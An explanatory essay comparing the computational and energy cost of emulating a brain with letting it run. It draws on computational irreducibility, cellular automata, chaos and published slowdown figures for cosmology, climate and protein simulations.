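# Emulating a brain compared with letting it run: which costs more, and when emulation pays

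## What is compared when a brain is emulated instead of left to run

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that behaves much as the original did. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this goal, and the meaningful progress it describes has been in worms, flies and young fish.

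One doubt about emulating a brain is that a computer usually needs more time and energy to imitate a physical system than the system itself needs to run. The system reaches its next state just by existing, whereas the computer must store a description of that state, calculate every change and move the results between memory and processor.

A pot of water on a stove, for example, boils without calculating anything. To simulate one litre of it, a programmer could divide the water into a uniform grid of cells half a micron across, which is about fine enough for the thin film of liquid under each growing bubble. The grid would have 8 × 10^15 cells. Storing five numbers per cell (three for velocity, one for pressure and one for temperature) would take about 320 petabytes for a single instant, as much as the memory of ten million laptops with 32 gigabytes each.

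Researchers therefore simulate much less than a pot. *Direct numerical simulation of nucleate boiling with a resolved microlayer* (Long, Pan and colleagues, 2025) simulates one steam bubble on a heated plate, and reduces the work by computing a single slice and rotating it about the bubble's axis. Half a millisecond of growth took about 680 core-hours on 48 cores (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). A 2022 simulation of the same half-millisecond by Bureš and Sato took about 400,000 core-hours on 336 cores. If all the cores were busy throughout, the newer simulation ran for 14 hours and the older one for seven weeks, to cover a small part of an event that lasts roughly ten milliseconds on a real stove. The amount of computation also depends heavily on how the program is written. The newer program needed almost 600 times fewer core-hours for the same physics because it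 used fine cells only where it needed them and could take longer steps in time.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule seems to have no canonical statement. Several writers have argued for parts of it, and each part is weaker than the whole.

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many physical systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome with much less work than going through their steps. He concluded that letting such a system run is in effect the most efficient way to learn its future. This claim is about the number of steps, so a computer that takes the same steps faster can still finish first. Irreducibility alone therefore does not make emulation slow or expensive.

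In *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), the physicist Richard Feynman required that the number of computer elements in an acceptable simulation grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time simulated. He thought simulations of classical physics could more or less meet this condition. Simulations of quantum physics on an ordinary computer could not, because a full description needs a number for every possible arrangement of the particles. For example, ten particles that can each be at any of 100 points have 10^20 possible arrangements. Even when a simulation meets the condition, a larger system takes more computing to simulate, whereas letting the system itself run requires no computing from the modeller.

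Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, wrote in 1945, "The best material model for a cat is another, or preferably the same cat" (quoted in BioMed Central's *How to model a cat and how not*, 2014). They were discussing the role of models in biology, and the line is about how good a model is, not its cost. It is relevant here because a more faithful imitation costs more.

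The rule about imitation is strong when the model keeps most of what the system does and weak when a modeller can safely leave most of it out. Astronomers can work out where Mars will be in the year 2300 in far less time than Mars will take to get there, because they ignore nearly everything else about Mars. This is coarse-graining, which replaces many small variables with a few averaged ones that still follow a usable rule. How strongly the rule about imitation applies to a brain therefore depends largely on what the brain does and how much of that a model must keep.

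### The brain as a running system

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron collects input through a tree of branches. When the input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that travels down an outgoing fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At the common kind of synapse, the spike releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Estimates of the number of synapses run from about 10^14 to 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

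The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or half a kilowatt-hour a day. Its parts all work at once, and a synapse changes its state without moving data to or from a separate memory. A model that stores just one number per synapse must hold at least a hundred trillion numbers. Estimates of the arithmetic needed differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of a neuron's machinery the model should include.

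### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that set the field's terms, takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means making one machine mimic the low-level workings of another. The roadmap defines a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as also mimicking its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. An emulation succeeds if it produces the same behaviour, "possibly with a speed difference", so one that takes a century to reproduce a second of thought still counts as an emulation.

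They make the idea exact in a footnote. Let a system have a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, and an output O that depends on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule, f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

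Taken strictly, this excludes chaotic systems, in which two almost identical starting states drift apart until they have little in common. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics, since a circuit of three neurons can already be chaotic. They therefore propose a softer standard. Brains work despite being noisy, so a model whose errors are smaller than the noise would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original might have behaved. Such an emulation can show something a particular person might do next month, but anyone who wants to know what that person will actually do has to wait and watch.

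Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either reach the stored trace of the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The diary model is also far cheaper to build and run than an emulation, so the low cost of simulating someone is not evidence that emulating them would be cheap.

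Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, uses "emulation" more narrowly, only for machines that people designed. An old games console has a specification that fixes which details matter, so a programmer can copy those, ignore the rest and get exactly the original behaviour. The brain evolved without a specification, so modellers have to guess which details matter, and Lee expects their small errors to grow as errors in a weather forecast do. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that emulators leave things out. Someone who emulates a computer, for example, copies what happens to the stored bits but not the electronics. They disagree with Lee about whether anyone can separate the details that matter in a brain from the rest.

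A model's level of detail is set by the smallest parts it represents. For a brain, these could be whole neurons, short stretches of a neuron's branches (called compartments), or molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the capacity of connections to change, and the time resolution. They also define a "minimal brain emulation", a threshold below which a model counts only as a simulation. They treat accuracy as a separate measurement, so a model can pass the threshold without being accurate. They consider it an open empirical question which details a faithful emulation needs.

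The level of detail is central to how much computation an emulation needs. A finer level means more state variables, the numbers that a model must keep and update, and often a shorter time step, the stretch of simulated time between updates. In the stability condition that Long and colleagues use for the boiling simulations, halving the width of a cell can shorten the time step by a factor of 2.8. A uniform three-dimensional grid also needs eight times as many cells, so doubling the resolution then takes about 23 times as much work. Brain models use different equations, so the factor will differ, but the increases in work from more variables and shorter steps still multiply.

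### What "cheaper" can mean

People who say that emulating a brain is cheaper or dearer than letting it run may have quite different costs in mind. Time is the simplest. It has a standard measure, the slowdown factor:

S = computing time / system time

When S is above 1, the model is slower than the system. For the bubble, S was about 100 million with the 2025 program and nearly nine billion with the 2022 program.

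Energy needs its own measure, because a large enough computer can sometimes buy speed with electricity. The energy ratio is the energy spent on simulating a stretch of time, divided by the energy the system uses in that time:

energy ratio = (computer power × S) / system power

An emulation can run faster than a brain and still use far more energy. Suppose a computer draws 10 megawatts and emulates a 20-watt brain with S = 5. An hour of brain time then takes five hours and 50,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $5,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The energy ratio is 10,000,000 × 5 / 20, or 2.5 million. If better software reduces S to 0.5 on the same machine, the emulation runs twice as fast as the brain but still uses 250,000 times as much energy. To match the brain's energy use at the brain's own speed, the computer would have to run on 20 watts.

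The comparison depends on what is counted as part of each system. A brain uses 20 watts, but it depends on a body that uses around 100 watts at rest. An emulation needs cooling, and probably a simulated body and surroundings. In the invented example, counting the whole body would divide the ratio by five, which hardly matters when the ratio is in the millions. It would matter a good deal if computers came close to the brain's efficiency.

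An emulation could use far more energy than a brain and still save its owner money, because a person's time can be worth far more than the electricity that would replace it. The comparison also depends on how the one-time cost of building the emulation is spread over the hours it runs, each of which has its own running cost. The one-time cost would be large, and it includes mapping which neurons connect to which, a map called a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of mapping at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Nobody expects to pay that, and zebrafish prices may not carry over to human neurons, but the figure explains why so much of the field's effort goes into cheaper mapping. Even with plenty of money,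 building an emulation would take effort, because someone must still find out how the brain's parts behave, which a map of connections doesn't show.

The remaining comparison is harm to the subject, which either option can cause. Experimenting on a model spares the animal or patient who would otherwise undergo the experiment, though the model itself could be harmed if it is conscious. But present methods of mapping every synapse start with a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick, so a person whose brain is mapped this way can no longer choose to let it run.

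### Four claimed exceptions

Scientists run simulations every day despite the rule. They usually justify this by saying that the system they are studying is hard to observe, very large, very small, or costly to run. Quanta Magazine (2018) lists the formation of galaxies, the masses of particles built from quarks, collisions between large atomic nuclei and the cycles of the sun, all of which physicists now study mainly by computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* adds that teachers use simulations in class to show processes that would be impractical, impossible or costly to show in a laboratory.

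Simulation can be worthwhile for different reasons. A galaxy runs without any effort from astronomers, but it takes hundreds of millions of years to turn once, and a coarse model gets there sooner. A protein folds by itself in a moment, using almost no energy. Simulating it atom by atom takes far more time and energy, but shows chemists where each atom goes. A simulated car crash may use more energy in electricity than the real one would have used in fuel, but the manufacturer still benefits because no car is destroyed. A model of the sun's interior can provide values for places no instrument can reach, provided that physicists already know enough about those places to write the equations. A brain could therefore be as hard to observe as the sun's interior, yet emulating it would not bring the same benefit if the model needs the very details that nobody can observe.

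## What theory says about predicting a system faster than it runs

A computer that needs a thousand operations to imitate one step of a system can still finish before the system does if it can skip enough steps. Astronomers can predict the position of Mars this way because an idealised planet follows a formula that gives its position on any date directly. If brains had such a formula, the number of operations needed to imitate each step would hardly matter. Theorists have studied when such shortcuts exist, mostly in systems far simpler than a brain.

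### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram argued in 1985 that a physicist can take a shortcut in predicting a system only by using a more sophisticated computation than the system can perform. Physicists can easily do this for a planet's motion. But computers are physical systems too, and some other physical systems can act as general-purpose computers. Wolfram expected no physical machine to be more capable than those, so the only way to learn what such a system will do is to watch it or simulate it step by step.

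Wolfram gave a fuller version in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). A system is universal if, with the right starting state, it can imitate any other computing system. Suppose some predictor could always outrun a universal system. The universal system can imitate the predictor, so the predictor would have to outrun itself, which he takes to be impossible.

The argument applies to universal systems, but how common these are in nature is much less clear. In 1985, Wolfram listed physical systems in which people knew how to construct universal computers, including electric circuits, gases of hard spheres with obstructions, and networks of chemical reactions. He conceded that these constructions were arcane, and that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only in them. He argued that irreducibility is in fact common. His main evidence was that scientists already studied many systems only by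 explicit simulation, because they knew few shortcuts. In a companion paper, *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems* (1985), he suggested that the basic origin of turbulence is complicated computation inside the fluid rather than noise from outside.

### An easy automaton and a hard one

Most of the exact work on irreducibility concerns cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules from 0 to 255.

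Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, lists the first rows that grow from a single 1:

```
   1
  101
 10001
1010101
```

The pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers turned into 1s and the even numbers into 0s. After t steps, the cell at position n (counting from the centre) has the value

cell(n, t) = C(t, k) mod 2, where k = (n + t)/2

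if n + t is even, and 0 if it is odd. C(t, k) is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from t, and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. After three steps, for example, the coefficients are 1, 3, 3 and 1. They are all odd, so the last row above has four 1s.

The coefficients are enormous for large t, but a test in the notes to Wolfram's book makes it unnecessary to calculate them. C(t, k) is odd unless k has a 1 in some binary place where t has a 0. Finding a cell's value after a million steps takes a comparison of two 20-digit binary numbers, whereas running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates. The number of 1s in the row after t steps is 2 to the power of the number of 1s in t's binary form. A million has seven 1s in binary, so the row after a million steps contains 128.

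Rule 110 looks no more complicated than Rule 90. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal, meaning that it can run any computer program, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. He encoded a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape) in the starting row, with one pattern in the middle and a repeating pattern on each side. Anyone with a formula for Rule 110 as quick as the one for Rule 90 could use it to predict the outcome of any computer program, but nobody knows a general shortcut for Rule 110.

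Some starting rows are still easy to predict under Rule 110. A row of 0s never changes, and a row of 1s turns into 0s after one step. The lack of a shortcut means only that no faster method works for every starting row.

The same caution applies to a well-known example from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R pentomino is a pattern of five live cells that expands rapidly and scatters debris. The philosopher Mark Bedau argued that the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let it run. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

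Bedau's example illustrates what having no shortcut is like, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Now that someone has run the pattern, anyone can look up the answer, so irreducibility can't strictly be a property of one finite case. Once the pattern settles, it can also be predicted without running it further. It produces several gliders, small shapes that move one cell diagonally every four steps, and simple arithmetic gives their positions at any later time.

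### Theorems and conjectures

A programmer can cut the number of steps a Turing machine takes by almost any fixed factor by packing several symbols into one and handling them together, though this requires a much larger table of rules. The claim that nobody can skip any steps is therefore false if taken literally. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) objects to Wolfram's original definition on related grounds. It argues that a system should still count as irreducible if the only way to reach step n is through steps that differ slightly from the system's own, but "slightly" is hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a formal definition of irreducibility that makes "slightly" precise. They proved that if a process meets this definition, no computation of its nth state can be faster than simulating the process. The theorem doesn't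 establish which physical processes meet the definition.

There are also standard theorems on how much one machine must pay to imitate another. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, show that a single universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine. If the original halts within T steps, the imitation halts within

C × T × log T

steps, where the logarithm is to base 2 and C depends on the original machine but not on its input. For a run of a million steps, log T is about 20. The universal machine stores the other machine's table of rules and its current state, and has to scan the table for every move, which is part of why it is slower. But this theorem gives a ceiling on the cost of imitation and doesn't show that imitation must be dearer. It also counts steps on a machine that does one thing at a time. Running Rule 110 for t steps takes t rounds of work if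 every cell has its own processor, but about t² cell updates if one processor does everything. A brain's parts all work at once, so this second kind of overhead matters for brains too.

The overhead can be far larger on a poorly suited machine. Rule 110 seemed to need exponentially many steps to simulate a Turing machine until Neary and Woods found a better way to program it. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports that the new method takes about t³ log t steps to simulate t steps, and mentions an unpublished improvement to t² log t.

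The strongest support for Wolfram's argument comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Suppose f(n) and g(n) are two limits on the number of steps for an input of length n. If f(n) log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about g(n) steps but not in about f(n). A draft of Arora and Barak's *Complexity Theory* (2006) includes a short proof.

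To prove a simple case, Arora and Barak define a machine D whose input is a description, n symbols long, of another machine. D simulates that machine on the same description for n^1.4 steps, then gives the opposite answer. Suppose some machine M always gave the same answer as D but needed only about n steps. Simulating M would take about n log n steps, which is less than n^1.4 once n is large, and padding M's description can make n as large as necessary. Given that description, D would finish simulating M and give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption. Hence no machine can compute D's answers in about n steps. A method that predicted every computation in far fewer steps than the computation takes would make this possible, so no such method exists.

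This theorem is about methods that work for every computation. A particular system can still have an excellent shortcut, as Rule 90 does, and the theorem does not help us decide whether a brain is more like Rule 90 or D.

Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, explain that predicting Rule 110 t steps ahead is "P-complete". This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that P-complete problems resist massive parallelism. If they are right, no practical number of processors can reduce the prediction time to something like a power of log t. Weaker shortcuts could still exist, such as a parallel method that takes the square root of t steps.

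People have also proved irreducibility in restricted settings. Wolfram searched all the roughly four billion Turing machines with four states and two symbols and found that none could speed up certain computations. A larger machine might, which is presumably why the Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* describes such results as proofs of "restricted forms" of irreducibility. *The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) adapts the reasoning behind machine D to physics, using an idealised experiment in which a particle scatters off a sharp wedge. But each of Gorard's systems combines a Turing machine with a physical process, so it isn't obvious what the result implies for physical systems that don't include a Turing machine.

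The broader claims are conjectures. In 1985, Wolfram "strongly suspected" that one class of complicated automata was generally universal, and he "expected" most chaotic systems to be irreducible. *Explorations in the Cellular Microworld*, an article about his work, noted that he believed irreducibility was widespread but could not yet prove it.

### Chaos is a different obstacle

People often run irreducibility together with chaos, but a system can have either without the other. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows roughly exponentially:

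error after time t ≈ starting error × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance, so its length is

t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / starting error)

If errors grow at a rate λ, making the starting error ten times smaller lengthens the forecast by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, however good the forecast already was. For example, if errors grow tenfold every ten seconds, each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by ten seconds. Rounding errors inside the computer grow just as measurement errors do, so doubling the length of a forecast takes roughly twice as many digits as well as twice as many steps. With ordinary long multiplication, that is about eight times the work.

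A simple system shows how chaos differs from irreducibility. Each step multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.72915, the next values are 0.2915, 0.915 and 0.15. This system is chaotic because an error grows tenfold at every step. It still has a perfect shortcut, since striking off the first t decimal digits gives the value after t steps. A forecaster needs to know the digits, though, and someone who knows the starting number to five places can say nothing about step six. With Rule 110, a programmer who knows the starting row exactly still has no known shortcut. Wolfram draws the same distinction in his book, where irreducibility is an obstacle even for someone who has all the information.

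Chaos severely limits forecasts of particular events, including the weather. According to *Prediction* (2010), the path of a single air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A faster computer doesn't help much, because the missing information was never in the model. The air reaches its next state without any measurements, so letting a system run has an advantage here that spending more on emulation can't easily overcome. This matters less if the aim is to produce one plausible course of events, which meets Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard for an emulation.

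### Quantum systems

Arora and Barak also discuss a stronger belief, that a Turing machine can simulate every physically realisable computer with at most polynomial overhead, so that t steps on the computer take at most t^c steps on the Turing machine, for some fixed c. They stress that even the weaker claim, that a Turing machine can simulate all such computers however many steps it takes, is a belief about nature and not a theorem. Quantum computers may be the most serious exception to the stronger claim.

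Feynman described why quantum systems are hard to simulate on an ordinary computer. A list of n values completely describes n ordinary two-state switches, but describing n two-state quantum parts that have interacted takes 2^n numbers in general, because the parts may no longer have separate states. Fifty parts need about 10^15 numbers, and three hundred need about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many quantum systems have simpler states that physicists can describe with far fewer numbers, so a simulation doesn't always need 2^n.

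A brain would be hopeless to emulate on an ordinary computer if thinking depended on quantum coherence across many of its parts, meaning that they stayed in a joint quantum state long enough to affect how neurons fire. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff are the best-known supporters of such a view. Most scientists who have considered it disagree, because a brain is warm and wet, and constant collisions between molecules should destroy such states very quickly. Quantum mechanics still governs the chemistry inside each neuron, but a modeller can measure how fast a channel in the cell's membrane opens and use that rate without calculating the quantum state of the channel's atoms.

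### Steps, seconds and joules

Irreducibility doesn't stop a faster computer from finishing first, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) also notes. A person working out one step of the R pentomino per minute on graph paper would need more than 18 hours to reach step 1,103. A laptop computes the same steps in well under a second.

In terms of the slowdown factor,

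S = (number of steps × computing time per step) / system time

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but it doesn't determine how much time or energy each step takes. Time per step depends on the hardware and on how much work the step involves, and energy per step varies enormously between machines. Even the minimum number of steps isn't always well defined. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some contrived problems, every program that solves the problem has a significantly faster alternative, so no fastest program exists.

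For a brain, the number of steps is also partly the modeller's choice, because a brain changes continuously, whereas a cellular automaton has steps by definition. A model with a time step of one millisecond takes 1,000 steps to cover a second of brain activity. A model that follows atoms in steps of a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) takes 10^15. Someone who claims that a brain is irreducible therefore has to say at which level of detail, and these two levels require vastly different amounts of computation.

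### Predicting an irreducible system coarsely

Irreducibility is also a claim about predicting every detail of a system, but people usually want to predict much less. Someone checking the temperature of a room, for example, doesn't need the paths of its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much it helps to predict less detail in all 256 of the simplest cellular automata.

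They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, throwing away some of the information. They then looked for a new rule that the coarse cells obeyed exactly. The requirement was that two routes give the same result for every starting row:

coarsen(run the fine rule for N × t steps) = run the coarse rule for t steps(coarsen the start)

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. They divided its row into blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. Any finite run of 1s loses a cell from each end at every step, so its length determines when it disappears. The coarse rule predicts what happens to the larger solid patches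 in Rule 146, but not the finer pattern around them.

The result is limited because nobody had proved that Rule 146 was irreducible, so it may have been an easy case all along. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible, and the only simple coarse rule they found for it was trivial. The sequence 01010 never appears under Rule 110 unless it was there at the start. If a block of five cells counts as 1 only when it contains that sequence, every block becomes 0 after one coarse step and stays there. This prediction is correct but useless. When they kept more information about Rule 110, they saved much less. With blocks of eleven cells, they could eliminate only 463 of the 2,048 possible block states, or under a quarter. They could also build an irreducible automaton with a useful coarse rule by running Rule 110 and Rule 128 side by side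 in the same cells and ignoring the Rule 110 half.

So even when the small parts of a system are irreducible, a rule that takes less computation than running the system may predict some larger feature of it, though not necessarily the feature that someone cares about. In Rule 146, only the solid patches are predictable. For a brain, the features of interest are presumably what the person says, does and remembers, and no theorem shows that these are irreducible. Wolfram only suspects that the steps in a human train of thought often are.

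A person with enough pencils and paper can follow the rules of any automaton, and is therefore as universal as Rule 110, so nobody has a general shortcut for predicting what that person will write down. But a forecaster who knows which automaton the person is working on can run it on a laptop and have the answer long before the person does, without modelling any neurons. Only the automaton's computation can't be shortened, and it is tiny compared with the activity of the brain carrying it out. Most of what people do isn't rule-following of this kind, and nobody has written down rules that would predict it. If such rules exist, researchers will probably have to find them the way Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for automata, by trying one way of leaving out detail after another and checking whether the coarse model still gives the right answer.

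## What simulations of other systems cost, and why they are run

People already simulate many systems besides brains, and have published the computing times for several of them. The ratio of computing time to the time the real system takes varies by about 25 powers of ten across these simulations. A simple estimate explains most of the difference.

### Estimating the slowdown factor

Suppose a model has N state variables, a computer needs f arithmetic operations to update each one, and every update moves the model forward by a time step Δt. Updating everything once takes N × f operations. One second of the system's time takes 1/Δt updates, and therefore N × f / Δt operations. A computer that performs C operations per second needs that number divided by C, in seconds, so the slowdown factor is

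S ≈ (N × f / Δt) / C

For example, a model with a million variables, 100 operations per variable and a time step of one second needs 100 million operations for each second of the system's time. A laptop that performs ten billion operations per second runs this model 100 times faster than the system (S = 0.01). If the physics requires time steps of a microsecond, the same laptop runs the model 10,000 times slower than the system.

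Combining this with the definition of the energy ratio gives a similar estimate for energy:

energy ratio ≈ (N × f / Δt) × energy per operation / system power

A faster computer always lowers S, but it lowers the energy ratio only if it also uses less energy per operation.

### Galaxies and the climate

The largest simulation of the universe to include gas as well as gravity (*OpenCosmo*, 2026) ran on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) reports that it followed four trillion particles in a cube 15.3 billion light years across. It covered the universe's history of about 13.8 billion years in 196 hours, so S was about 1.6 × 10^-12, and the simulation ran roughly 600 billion times faster than the universe itself.

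The simulation ran this fast mainly because its time steps were long, although Frontier is also very fast. It had 625 main steps, which average 22 million years each. Frontier sustained about 4.2 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly a quarter of the theoretical maximum of the nodes in use. At that rate, the whole run took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Spread over 13.8 billion years, that is fewer than 700,000 operations per second of cosmic time. A desktop computer from the early 1990s could do arithmetic at about that rate, although it could not have stored the particles, which take up 150 terabytes or more.

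Early in the run, the computer needed about nine million operations to move one particle forward by one main step. Later, as gas collapsed into dense clumps, the program had to take up to thousands of smaller steps within each main one. A matching simulation with gravity alone finished in under 12 hours, about one-sixteenth of the time. Even with the extra physics, the simulation ran far faster than the universe evolves.

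The model can take such long steps because it leaves out almost all detail. At the average density of the universe, each pair of particles (one of gas and one of dark matter) represents about two billion times the mass of the sun. A galaxy like the Milky Way consists of several hundred pairs, with no individual stars. Averaged rules determine how quickly gas turns into stars and how exploding stars heat their surroundings, and the team adjusted these rules to match observations. Cosmologists compare the statistics of the roughly 570,000 simulated galaxy clusters with those of real clusters, because the simulated clusters don't correspond to individual real ones. The simulation would therefore be of little use for copying a particular galaxy.

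The simulation also used far less energy than the system it modeled. If Frontier drew about 20 megawatts, the run used 3.9 million kilowatt-hours, or $390,000 worth of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A single star like the sun, shining for 13.8 billion years, would emit about 10^31 times as much energy. Simulation saves astronomers time rather than money, since they don't pay for the energy stars emit.

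The Earth's climate changes much faster than a galaxy, so simulating it requires much shorter time steps. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the whole planet's atmosphere, land and ocean, with carbon moving between them, on a grid with cells about 1.25 kilometres across. The model had 7.9 × 10^11 state variables. About half of them described the atmosphere, which the computer updated every ten seconds of simulated time. The model ran on 20,480 chips of the German supercomputer JUPITER and simulated 145.7 days of climate per day of computing, so S was about 0.007.

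Simulating a year took two and a half days and, if each chip drew its full 680 watts, about 840,000 kilowatt-hours. The Earth absorbs around 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the simulation used less than a trillionth of the energy the Earth absorbs in a year.

S depends heavily on the grid spacing. Halving the spacing gives four times as many columns of air and roughly halves the longest usable time step, so the work increases eightfold. The American model SCREAM simulated 458 days per day on most of Frontier, with cells 3.25 kilometres across. Klocke and colleagues estimate that it would simulate only 26 days per day at 1.25 kilometres. For their own program on these chips, they put the practical limit at about 3,200 days per day with cells 40 kilometres across, which is enough to simulate a century in under two weeks.

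A coarse grid reduces accuracy because many clouds are smaller than a cell. Modellers replace these clouds with a rule, such as one linking a cell's average humidity to its average cloudiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the real relationship between the two is less simple. With cells about a kilometre wide, the model can compute the main storm-forming motions from the equations of air flow and needs fewer such rules.

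Climate models also show why C is hard to determine from a computer's specification. Each variable needs little arithmetic but depends closely on its neighbours, so memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, limits how fast the model runs. The C in the estimate must therefore be the rate the computer reaches on the actual problem.

Researchers would have a reason to simulate the climate even if the model ran no faster than the planet, because they can't try several scenarios on one Earth. Klocke and colleagues calculate that the JUPITER supercomputer, at full capacity, could simulate two thirty-year scenarios of future warming three times each in slightly less than half a year. The repeats matter because chaos makes each run turn out differently.

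### Molecules

Proteins are at the other extreme. The usual way to simulate one is molecular dynamics, which treats each atom as a point, calculates the forces on it and moves it slightly. The time steps must be very short because atoms vibrate quickly. *ILVES* (2025) gives the accepted rule as at least five steps per period of every vibration. With the lengths of chemical bonds held fixed, the usual step is two femtoseconds. Also fixing the angles of bonds to hydrogen raises the limit to about 6.4 femtoseconds.

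Protein folding takes microseconds to milliseconds, so simulating it takes billions to trillions of steps, according to *Streaming Molecular Dynamics Simulation Data for On-the-fly Processing and Analysis* (2026). The company D. E. Shaw Research built a series of computers called Anton for this one task. Shaw and Moraes (2021) report in *Anton 3* that a 512-node machine simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day, which makes S about 860 million.

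Ordinary supercomputers are much slower. Welch, Laughton and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications*, report that one node simulates a million atoms at an average of two nanoseconds per day, which makes S about 4 × 10^13. Even at their best speed of five nanoseconds per day, simulating a millisecond would take almost 550 years, compared with ten days on Anton 3.

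The cosmological simulation had four million times as many particles as the one on Anton, yet it ran much faster than the system it simulated, while Anton's runs much slower. The difference comes from the time step, Δt. A main step in the cosmological simulation covered about 3.5 × 10^29 times as much simulated time as a two-femtosecond step.

Using more computers doesn't solve the problem. A climate modeller with a larger machine can use a finer grid and keep all the processors busy, but a protein has a fixed number of atoms, and the steps have to happen in order. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), about a widely used molecular dynamics program, therefore focuses mainly on reducing the time per step. Welch and colleagues found that spreading a simulation over many nodes can also triple the energy used per simulated nanosecond. Researchers can instead run many short simulations at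 once and combine them statistically, but according to *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026), the results are reliable only if the short runs cover enough of the molecule's possible states.

Faster chips help only up to a point. AIwire's *Cerebras Sets New Record in Molecular Dynamics at 1.1M Simulations per Second* (2024) reports a claim by the chip company Cerebras and three American national laboratories that one of its processors performed 1.1 million steps per second, 748 times the speed possible on Frontier. With steps of two femtoseconds, S would still be about 450 million. To run as fast as the molecule, a computer would have to finish each step in two femtoseconds, but light travels only 0.6 microns in that time, so no signal could cross a chip.

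The energy ratio is even worse. A motor protein that uses 100 molecules of ATP (the cell's fuel) per second draws roughly 8 × 10^-18 watts. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) gives the power of each chip as 360 watts, so 512 chips draw about 184 kilowatts. Simulating any period of this protein's activity would take about 2 × 10^31 times the energy the protein uses in that period.

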